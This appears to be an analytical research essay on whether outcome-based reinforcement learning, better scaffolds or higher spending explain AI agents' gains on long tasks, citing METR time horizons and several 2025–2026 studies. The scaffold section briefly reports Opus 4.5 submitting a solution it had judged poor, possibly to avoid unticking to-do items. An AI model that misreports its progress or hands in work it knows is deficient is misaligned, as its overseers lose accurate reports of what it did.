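| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |

These figures come from the discussion on *tdko's Shortform*. Steady growth from o3 to GPT-5 would have reached about 124 minutes by Grok 4's release date, so Grok 4 was slightly below OpenAI's line. In the adding task, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 384 for Grok 4.

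Grok 4 did not stand out for coherence, though it should have if coherence depended only on how much computing power a developer used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used similar amounts without saying so, or used better training tasks. xAI may also have used much of its computing power on mathematics and science questions, which would fit R1's small gain as an agent. Grok 4 is therefore better evidence against a simple relation between computing power and coherence than against an effect of the training.

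### Chaining short problems into long ones

Open experiments can control factors that companies don't disclose. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to handle longer problems by practising on chains of short ones. They linked school mathematics problems so that each depended on the answer to the one before. In one example, the first problem is to work out how much someone earns from babysitting, the next involves a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and the last involves a letter whose number of pages is the answer to the wallet problem. The model receives the whole chain at once and gets a reward only if its final answer is right.

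The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared it with models given the same total amount of training, but only on single problems or only on chains of five. The table shows the percentage of chains each model solved.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | Gradually longer chains |
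|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems improved the model's performance on single problems but hardly helped with anything longer. Starting with chains of five problems also failed because the model almost never earned a reward, as the threshold argument predicts. Only training on chains that gradually grew longer produced a large gain, which extended to lengths the model had never practised.

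The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if it did equally well on each problem in a chain, it should have solved 69% of chains of two. It solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues therefore separate the accuracy on a single problem, p, from a second factor, σ, which covers whatever else a longer chain demands, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The chance of still being right after problem j is

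s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

For a chain of two, this gives a σ of about 0.51 before training (0.351 / 0.828²) and about 0.79 after (0.585 / 0.860²). Single-problem accuracy, p, rose by only three percentage points. On chains of five, that improvement alone would have multiplied the success rate by about 1.2, but the actual rate rose by a factor of 2.75.

This is the clearest evidence that outcome training can improve coherence separately from single-step skill. However, some of σ may arise because feeding one answer into the next problem can produce awkward numbers, which make the later problems harder in themselves. The trained model still failed nine out of ten five-problem chains, and it did all its work in a single text, with no tools and no feedback from an environment.

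The benefits partly carried over to other kinds of problem. The score on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. The score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, but the score on geometry puzzles fell slightly. *R-Horizon* (2025), which also trains models on chains of existing problems, reports that the training helps them divide their reasoning better between the problems in a chain.

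Motwani and colleagues also analysed why the order of training matters. In their simplified analysis, the useful signal in a batch of N attempts is proportional to N times the success rate. Success rates fall exponentially with the length of the chain, so a developer who trains only on full-length chains needs exponentially more attempts as chains get longer. If the model masters each length before moving to the next, the required batch grows only in proportion to the length. The analysis assumes that the model doesn't forget the shorter chains. The version of *h1* presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, says only that the method "could" achieve this reduction.

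### Training agents on longer tasks

*h1* changed the length of the practice problems, but the model still answered each one in a single response. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, also from ICML 2026, varied the number of actions that an agent had to take. The researchers found that length alone makes training unstable, so they tried to shorten the tasks for the agent, either by giving it actions that combine several steps or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation.

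For training purposes, a task's length depends on how many decisions the agent has to get right, not how many hours it takes. Training that rewards the agent for each subgoal is not purely outcome-based.

Imitation may generalise to longer tasks less well than reinforcement learning does. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct examples of four-step tasks until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. The tasks and models differ from those in the ICML study, so this is only weak evidence of a difference between the two methods.

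Tencent's *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with tasks closer to real work. The team trained an existing Qwen model with 122 billion parameters to operate a computer by typing commands, with more than 300 tool calls on some tasks. They fine-tuned it on examples, then applied reinforcement learning on 15,000 synthetic tasks. They tested it on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they kept separate from the training tasks. The KLong team also used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and reported results on reproducing research papers.

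| Stage | T1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | KLong on PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.8% | 38.6% |
| After imitation of examples | 49.4% | 55.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 62.6% |

Reinforcement learning produced nearly three-quarters of T1's gain but little more than a quarter of KLong's. The tests and training differ too much for this comparison to show why, but reinforcement learning's share of the gain clearly varies.

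T1's improvement of 14.6 percentage points means it solved 13 more of the 89 tasks. This is a large effect for one stage of training with the same underlying model, and it put T1 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness. T1 solved all the debugging tasks, although debugging made up only 1.3% of its training tasks. This is consistent with T1 having learned to find and repair errors in general, but the 89 tasks can't have included many debugging tasks.

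T1's reward depends on how many of a task's several automatic checks the finished work passes. Tencent's first attempt used an all-or-nothing reward and never did better than imitation alone. That attempt may also have used different training tasks, since one of Tencent's task collections allowed only pass-or-fail rewards, but the result still suggests that partial credit was important for tasks of this length. T1 is good evidence for training on the results of long tasks, but not for doing so with an all-or-nothing reward.

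The KLong team's imitation stage raised the average number of turns per task from 115 to 733, so a model can learn to keep going by copying another model. But more persistence is not always better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on attempts of different lengths. Agents trained on the shortest attempts gave up too early, and those trained on the longest kept working on tasks they had already solved. On one text-editing task, an agent trained on fairly short attempts succeeded in 5 of 8 runs, averaging 13 rounds of action. An agent trained on attempts twice as long succeeded in 3 of 8, averaging 23. When the second agent failed on a different task, extracting data from a web page, it often had a working program and noticed a trivial formatting problem. It then either kept making the same correction or introduced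 an error that broke the program.

### Sessions without resets

Most training and testing starts each task in a clean environment. When an agent works continuously, as an employee does, its mistakes on one task are still there when it starts the next. Romain Froger and colleagues studied such agents in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). They turned two existing tests, one made up of software engineering tasks, into sequences in which the agent's files, memory and earlier actions carry over.

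Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. Froger and colleagues then trained agents on whole sequences, so that an early action could affect the rewards for later tasks. According to Voss, this made the agents more reliable in continuous work, and the improvement carried over to kinds of tasks they had not been trained on. Voss gives no before-and-after scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

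*CRONOS* (2026) tests a similar idea in robotics. It compares robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning with frequent scene resets to models trained with fewer resets. When given four tasks in a row, both groups did about equally well on the first. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time with fewer resets and 26% with frequent ones, and the gap was proportionally wider by the fourth. This is the pattern to expect if fewer resets improved coherence rather than skill at each task. Robot arms are very different from language agents, though. Both groups also had reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows the value of longer practice but doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training.

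### The dispute over new abilities

Supporters of the elicitation view can accept all these gains and still argue that the base model already had the abilities. Their main evidence is Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts.

Pass@k, the measure they used, is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems in a test, where p is the model's chance of solving a problem on a single attempt. Suppose a test has 60 easier problems and 40 harder ones. The base model solves the easier problems 40% of the time and the harder ones 2%. Training raises its success rate on the easier problems to 90% but stops it from using the unusual approaches that sometimes worked on the harder ones.

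| Model | Easier problems | Harder problems | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 2% | 25% | 97% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 54% | 60% |

The trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model on a single attempt, but the base model solves far more of the test when each gets 128 attempts. Real models can show a similar pattern because reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more common and others rarer. Motwani and colleagues cite evidence that the variety of a model's answers shrinks quickly during training, after which the model stops improving.

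One reply is that most experiments stop too early or run out of problems hard enough to teach the model anything. *h1* reports that gradually lengthening the chains of problems allowed up to five times as many training steps before progress stopped. But extra training wasn't enough by itself, since a model trained for the same amount on single problems gained almost nothing on longer chains.

The other reply is that training can combine old skills into new ones. Motwani and colleagues tested their models on chains of six, seven and eight problems, all longer than those used in training. Even with 128 attempts, the model that had practised on chains solved clearly more of them than the original model did. When a model was trained only on single problems, the original model soon caught up with it, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Both sides may therefore be right about the kind of training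 they studied. Other researchers have reported that agents that practise with tools over many turns also seem to go beyond their base models.

*h1* says that its model learned "genuinely new" capabilities, but 128 attempts are too few to establish this. If the original model could solve a chain once in 10,000 attempts, it would have only about a 1.3% chance of solving it in 128, so it would look almost the same as a model that couldn't solve it at all. The original model had also already been fine-tuned, and may have lost some of its base model's variety.

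### Pass@k on tasks with hundreds of steps

The rarity of success is an even bigger problem on the long tasks that matter most for coherence. Suppose a task has 300 steps, and the agent has to get through every one, either by making no errors or by repairing those it makes. The table shows how success on the whole task depends on the chance of getting through each step.

| Chance per step | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 128 | At least one success in 1,024 |
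|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.9% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.00002% | 0.003% | 0.02% |

By the usual reading of pass@k, a base model that gets each step right 99% of the time already has the ability to do this task and one at 95% lacks it, although the difference is only four percentage points per step. At this length, pass@k mainly measures reliability per step, which is a large part of what coherence means. A base model that fails in all 1,024 attempts may be able to do every part of the task, but not reliably enough to complete the whole, so its failure doesn't show that training created a new skill.

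The test is also expensive. A single attempt at reproducing a research paper can take 12 hours, so 128 attempts run one after another could take 64 days, and 1,024 could take about 17 months. Developers can run attempts in parallel, but they would still have to pay for all of them on every task.

A method that uses less compute is to give the model a correct record of the work so far and ask only for the next action. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* does this with a small model before any fine-tuning. On sixteen-step tasks, the model chose the right action 36% of the time when given a correct history, but it never completed a whole task by itself. Pass@k would not detect this partial ability.

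But a model given a correct history doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes, which is the main difficulty in staying coherent. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model that does well when continuing other people's correct work may do much worse after its own errors. A better test for long tasks would start the base model and the trained model from the same half-finished work, including its mistakes, and compare how often each recovers.

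## Whether scaffolds, spending or other causes explain the gains

Experiments on open models show that outcome training can improve coherence, but not how much it contributed to the progress of the leading agents. Developers also built better scaffolds and spent more on each task over the same period. Better scaffolds probably explain little of the growth in METR's time horizons. AI systems were doing some of the research by late 2025, but that was too late to explain the growth in 2024 and most of 2025. The effect of spending is harder to separate from that of outcome training, because a model's ability to use a large budget comes largely from the training.

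### Commercial scaffolds and simple loops

If better scaffolds had caused the gains, the newest models should do much worse without them. Some readers of METR's results suspected that Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to programmers, would give much longer horizons than METR's own scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026.

METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. In the more elaborate Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and the software carries out the highest-rated action. Codex is also a simple loop, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can start sub-agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both commercial scaffolds give the model much longer instructions, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and their developers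 have tuned them to their own models.

METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. To check whether chance could explain the differences, it repeatedly resampled the results with replacement and recalculated both time horizons each time (a bootstrap). Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex did better than Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, so the evidence slightly favors Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant.

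The test may have been a little unfair to the commercial scaffolds, which are designed for a person to check in now and then. METR's tasks have no user, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. The researcher who ran the test suggested that the model may have avoided unticking items on its list. The researcher also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better in that scaffold, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, which has recently doubled about every four months.

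ReAct dates from 2022, before GPT-4, and METR's older tests mostly used Triframe or a scaffold very similar to ReAct. Opus 4.5 reached a time horizon of nearly five hours in that kind of scaffold, so recent advances in scaffolds can't account for much of the growth on METR's chart. A scaffold also doesn't help a model too weak to use it. METR's David Rein told AXRP that GPT-2 fails completely in the scaffold METR uses for recent models.

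The comparison included no old models, which is an important gap. Claude Code might have helped GPT-4 a great deal, and newer models might need it less because they have learned to do the same things themselves.

### Why other comparisons find large effects

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2026. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on various agentic tests, usually with one general scaffold and one made for each test. In some cases, switching a model to the specialised scaffold cut the cost of the same accuracy about 100-fold. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold could be equivalent to up to two years of falling prices.

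In the same study, a regression using only the cost of each run and which test it came from explained about 52% of the variation in accuracy, measured in log-odds. Adding the identity of the scaffold raised that share more than adding the identity of the model.

This result depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were in the data. All 18 models came from leading developers, so they were fairly similar. If the data had included GPT-2, the choice of model would have explained far more. The regression also held cost constant, which may hide part of better models' advantage if they tend to cost more.

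The measured benefit of a scaffold depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues measured all their results against HAL's general scaffold, which makes the model write a Python program for every action, even to search the web. They point out that the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline with no tools. METR compared two good scaffolds with two others that already worked well.

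METR's measure also differs from HAL's because it gives an agent full credit for finishing a task, whether the agent uses one million tokens or seven million. A scaffold that wastes most of its tokens would look bad in HAL's data but could still do well on METR's chart.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 programming tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times. This supports the simplest way to reconcile METR with Gundlach and colleagues, which is that a scaffold can greatly change the cost of agentic work while having little effect on which tasks the agent can finish.

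The harnesses did change how the agents failed. With both models, agents in one harness mostly failed through bad reasoning, those in another failed to check their work or ran out of turns, and those in the third idled until time ran out. Vats and Golev conclude that these patterns come from the harness. Someone who watched only one of these agents could easily have blamed the model for a lapse in coherence that the harness caused.

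Scaffolds can also change accuracy a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and reading files, using a simple loop and two scaffolds that plan separately from acting. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, and the scaffolds with separate planning recovered more often from errors partway through. Starace had predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but they did not.

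However, the 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan first may only replace planning that the model would have done with reasoning on, so the gap may be smaller in normal use.

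None of these studies tracks scaffolds over time. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data to do so, and METR compared scaffolds that people were using in the same months. To learn how much scaffolds contributed to progress since 2024, researchers would have to run models from different years in scaffolds from different years.

The nearest thing to such a test is a result from Pimpale and colleagues, cited by Starace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR's formula for the time horizon can be used to roughly estimate the size of this gain. It sets the odds of success at (h/t)^b, where h is the horizon, t is the task length and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so multiplying the odds by k multiplies the horizon by k^(1/b). The odds here rose from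 0.49 to 1.65, a factor of 3.3, which would make the horizon 3.3 times as long if b = 1 and about 7.5 times as long if b = 0.6.

That is 1.7 to 2.9 doublings, whereas METR's horizons doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. So even a large gain from better elicitation would leave most of the growth unexplained. Elicitation could matter more outside METR's tests, because ordinary users went from pasting code into a chat window to giving an agent the whole program.

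### Spending on each task

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that developers had stopped getting much from larger pretraining runs by late 2024. Instead, they increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the amount finished models used for each answer. He thinks the increase per answer produced most of the gains.

Ord's estimate of the exchange rate between the two comes from OpenAI's benchmark results for its reasoning models. In Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a 100-fold increase in inference compute gives the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in the computing power for reinforcement learning. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each, as

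a log₁₀(I) + c log₁₀(R)

where I is inference compute and R is the computing power for reinforcement learning, then 2a = 4c and c is half of a. Ten times more reinforcement learning is therefore worth only about 3.2 times more inference. Ord thinks that developers could afford such steep increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from almost nothing. He expects most later gains to come from longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time.

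Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves answers of a fixed length a little, but helps mostly by letting models use longer reasoning productively. His exchange rate may differ for agents, which can use extra tokens to run tests and try other approaches as well as to think.

Epoch AI replied that harder tasks often need more steps, whoever does them, so the first model that can do a new kind of task will usually be expensive to run. But the cost of doing the same task then falls quickly. If it falls tenfold a year, a task that costs $100 when an agent first manages it will cost $1 two years later. A larger budget alone would not make the old tasks cheaper.

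The meaning of holding spending constant is also unclear when tasks get longer. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of an agent that does a one-minute task for $1, a two-minute task for $2 and a four-minute task for $4. Its spending per task rises, but it always spends $1 per minute of human work. Rein answered in September 2025 that METR's limit was about 8 million tokens, roughly six Bibles' worth of text, and that on longer tasks this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person.

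Greenblatt observed that turning reasoning on seemed to help OpenAI's models with agentic software work but not Anthropic's. One user disagreed, having found that Claude Code's highest reasoning setting made a difference. If Greenblatt is right, longer reasoning can't be the main cause of Anthropic's gains on this work, since its models do about as well without reasoning. But more spending could still be the main cause, because a model can take more actions even with reasoning turned off.

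METR's scaffold comparison gives more direct evidence. Because 8 million tokens might have been too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, METR ran the model again with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Past some point, then, an agent's time horizon depends on something other than its token budget. The result doesn't show how much of the agent's success depended on the first 8 million tokens.

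Besides the simultaneous changes that Epoch AI points out, there is a difficulty that even a perfect experiment would face. Training and spending may each be worth little without the other. Suppose an old model and a new one have these time horizons (the numbers are invented):

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| New model | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

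The horizon grew from 10 minutes to 80, or by three doublings. Counting the new training first credits it with one doubling and the larger budget with two. Counting the budget first credits it with about a quarter of a doubling and the training with the remaining 2.7. Both splits come from the same four numbers, so part of the disagreement with Ord is about which cause to count first.

The right-hand column, where the budget is ample for both models, is the better test of outcome training. METR's comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is fairly close to that test, but the same comparison for a model with heavy agentic training would be far more useful.

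Money spent on running one model can also help train the next. A developer can pay for many expensive attempts, keep the successful ones and train the next model on them. KLong did this with attempts from another company's model. The next model may then succeed on its first attempt. Its lower cost would seem to come from better training alone, even though the training examples came from earlier spending on inference.

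### AI-assisted research and the Mythos models

The best evidence that AI has sped up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

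Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

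METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, other causes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. METR calls this judgment very uncertain, and thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted parts of it. The company told METR that it did so to avoid helping other developers.

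An earlier calculation makes a large effect plausible. In July, METR (2026) asked what it would mean for research if Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output grows by a factor of

M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go into coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows 2.8-fold. The other models METR tried also gave more than double. All of them assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Progress wouldn't speed up by the same factor in any case, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

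People disagree about whether Anthropic's scores show faster progress or mainly a jump when it built Mythos. By Anthropic's figures, the index rose about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. The first public version of Mythos scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead, but Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1 point above it. We would expect this pattern if Mythos did well because it was bigger, since anything that sped up Anthropic's research should have helped Opus 4.7 too.

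Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump, with progress continuing at the same rate as before. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A jump and a faster pace could both be real. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fit the data well. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised the estimate to 1.69 times the old rate.

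Arithmetic gives a similar answer. At 1.9 times the old rate, the index would gain about 26 points in a year instead of 14. A one-off jump of 5.8 points would account for nearly half of the extra 12, and the rest would require growth about 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's headline figure may therefore reflect both a one-off gain from a larger base model and a real but smaller speed-up.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how much better Mythos is than Opus 4.7, and wonders whether METR means only that growth in computing power doesn't explain the steeper slope.

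nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation, which would give outcome training the credit for both accelerations. On Epoch's index, the speed-up of 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their progress also became about twice as fast. Each company had one such change. nostalgebraist asks why the second should need a new explanation, when it could be Anthropic starting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI.

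This fits METR's view that something other than AI contributed in late 2025. It is also compatible with steady growth in total training compute, because Anthropic could have moved a larger share of it to reinforcement learning.

The time horizons fit this explanation less well. Anthropic's models went from 4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 54 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every three months. From then until Opus 4.5 in November 2025, they doubled a little more slowly, in just under four months. If Anthropic had started late on the training that makes agents coherent, its horizons should have grown slowly at first and then faster. Some of the early growth was catching up, because Claude 3 Opus was well below the trend, but the index and the horizons clearly differ on when Anthropic's progress sped up.

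Even if METR is right about the 80%, outcome training may have been one of the main ways the extra research improved the models, because AI-assisted research can speed up work on that training too.

Whatever causes the gains, a company can cross its own warning thresholds before it recognises that it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

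### Scaffolding that models learn

Developers now train models to summarise and store their own progress on long tasks, work that scaffolds used to do.

*Reasoning Cache*, another ICML 2026 paper, does this for mathematics. The model works for a while, summarizes its progress, and continues from the summary without the full history. *Reasoning Cache* trained a small model to reason from such summaries with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, then tested it with 512,000. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 40% to 70%, so training on short stretches was enough for the model to benefit from a budget 32 times as large. But this result combines all three causes, since the software runs the loop of summaries, the training makes the model better at using them, and the large budget allows the extra work. Other developers have used the idea in commercial products, such as OpenAI's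 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the scaffold from those of the training. It introduces the Coding Agent Memory Gym, a set of long tasks in shopping, software repair, web research and machine learning. The software clears the agent's active history during a task, but the agent keeps a folder of files where it can write notes. Before each clearing, it has to update a short file with whatever it needs to continue.

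The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 12,800 of its own attempts. The reward depended on how well the model did the task, with nothing extra for keeping good notes. They also gave the untrained model two existing memory systems, and trained the same model with two other approaches to memory.

| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with the folder of files | 17.4% |
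| Untrained, with the memory system Letta Code | 17.8% |
| Untrained, with the memory system Mem0 | 19.7% |
| Trained with special memory tools | 25.3% |
| Trained to compress its history | 48.0% |
| Trained with the folder of files | 54.4% |

Changing the memory system of the untrained model raised its score by at most 2.3 points, while training the model with the same files raised it by 37. A scaffold evidently does little for a model that hasn't learned what to write down or when to look it up. During training, the agent went from saving, retrieving and using something beyond the compulsory notes in 8% of attempts to doing so in 21%.

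More than half of the gain came from the shopping tasks, where success rose from 12% to 97%. Not all of the gain came from memory. On software repair, the model with special memory tools almost never used them, yet it reached 26.6%, the same as the model with files. Most of the improvement there probably came from ordinary skill at the task. The model was also very small, and a stronger one might get more from a memory system without further training.

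The experiment also gives some support to the elicitation view. Even before reinforcement learning, ordinary file commands came much more naturally to the model than special memory tools, presumably because pretraining included a lot of code. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights only slightly. Luo and colleagues conclude that it brought out an ability that pretraining on code had prepared.

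METR's comparison is easier to explain if models learn to do what their scaffolds made them do. A model that has learned to plan and take notes needs only a simple loop and somewhere to write. But then a test in a simple loop doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's as cleanly as it seems to, because the model may have learned to plan and take notes from a scaffold that engineers spent years improving. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, though they can't show that it does.

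Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, argue that coherence on the longest tasks is a property of the harness, because a job that lasts for days outgrows the model's active history and outlasts the program the model runs in. In the harness they built, a clock starts a new session of the model, which reads a short file describing the state of the work, decides what to do, and must update the file before it can stop. Other sessions carry out the jobs, and a reviewer with no memory of the conversation checks the plans for mistakes.

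Over ten days, the agent reproduced a published result about reinforcement learning. It kept track of the goal through 211 of these cycles and 47 resets of its history, with no change to the model's weights. It also learned from experience in a limited sense. When a session stopped while a job it was supposed to watch was still running, the agent added a rule to the instructions for all later sessions. After it happened again, a check was added to the harness to prevent it, and the problem did not come back.

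This is good evidence that a harness can keep work on course for much longer than a single session could. It is weaker evidence that the model's training doesn't matter, because Nijkamp and colleagues did not try the harness with an older model or the same model in a simpler harness. They call the run "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". A person also checked in once a day, and the agent referred 25 questions to them, so some of the coherence came from human help.

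The harness also needs a model that can judge what to write in a short file and act sensibly on what it reads there. The small untrained model in the Coding Agent Memory Gym had a similar file to continue from but still failed about five out of six tasks.

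## What developers claim and what they disclose

AI companies have reported agents working on their own for 7 hours, then for 30 hours, then for 8 days. These reports indicate that long runs are possible, but they are weak evidence that outcome training caused a sudden gain in coherence, because they rarely include a success rate and few link the long run to a particular kind of training. Alibaba has published one model's scores before and after training on attempts that last hours, which is more useful evidence.

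Developers said more about what caused their models' abilities when the models worked on shorter tasks. In 2024, OpenAI credited o1's abilities to reinforcement learning. In 2025, xAI emphasised how much of this training Grok 4 had received, though the model's time horizon was unremarkable for its date. Announcements about long autonomous work mostly describe what an agent did and leave out how the developer made it capable of that work.

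### From 7 hours to eight days

The best-known claim comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025), which says the company observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The figure for Claude Opus 4, four months earlier, was seven hours. Edwards (2025) noted in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* that the company gave no specific details of the tasks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* that the model built an entire software application with minimal oversight. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* adds that it wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had finished.

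A customer gave the same number. *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Sean Ward, chief executive of iGent AI, praising the model for "30+ hours of autonomous coding". But the quotation comes from Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic chose which customers to include.

Anthropic did not attribute the 30 hours to reinforcement learning or any other training. If anything, it gave some credit to the scaffold in its announcement. On the same day, it released a memory tool and a feature for editing the model's working history, and said they would let agents "run even longer".

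Later claims are larger. VentureBeat reports that Alibaba claimed its model Qwen3.7-Max worked continuously for about 35 hours. The table lists the main announcements with an example of the work.

| Model | Announced | Claimed working time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | More than 30 hours | An application of about 11,000 lines |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | More than 24 hours | Restructuring the code of OpenAI's own programming tool |
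| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Longer than any earlier Claude model | Changes across a 50-million-line program at the payments company Stripe |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Several days | Reproducing a research paper and improving on its results |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Eight days | An operating system |

余 (2026), in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, describes how Claude Fable 5 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code without a break. The resulting software starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, likewise advertises engineering work that runs "for days". The page compares the model's benchmark scores with those of other models, but does not separate the effect of training from the effects of the scaffold and computing power.

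### Why 30 hours is weak evidence

Running time is a poor measure of difficulty. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, generates 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, and assuming about 10 tokens a line, a model could write all 11,000 lines in about 35 minutes, so Sonnet 4.5 must have spent most of the 30 hours on something else. It may have tested the program and fixed its mistakes, which would be a sign of coherence, but it may also have repeated failed commands or waited for slow software.

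Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means putting it in a form that a computer can check. An earlier Anthropic model spent the same amount of time on the 11,000-line application, which was a much easier task, so running time alone would show no improvement.

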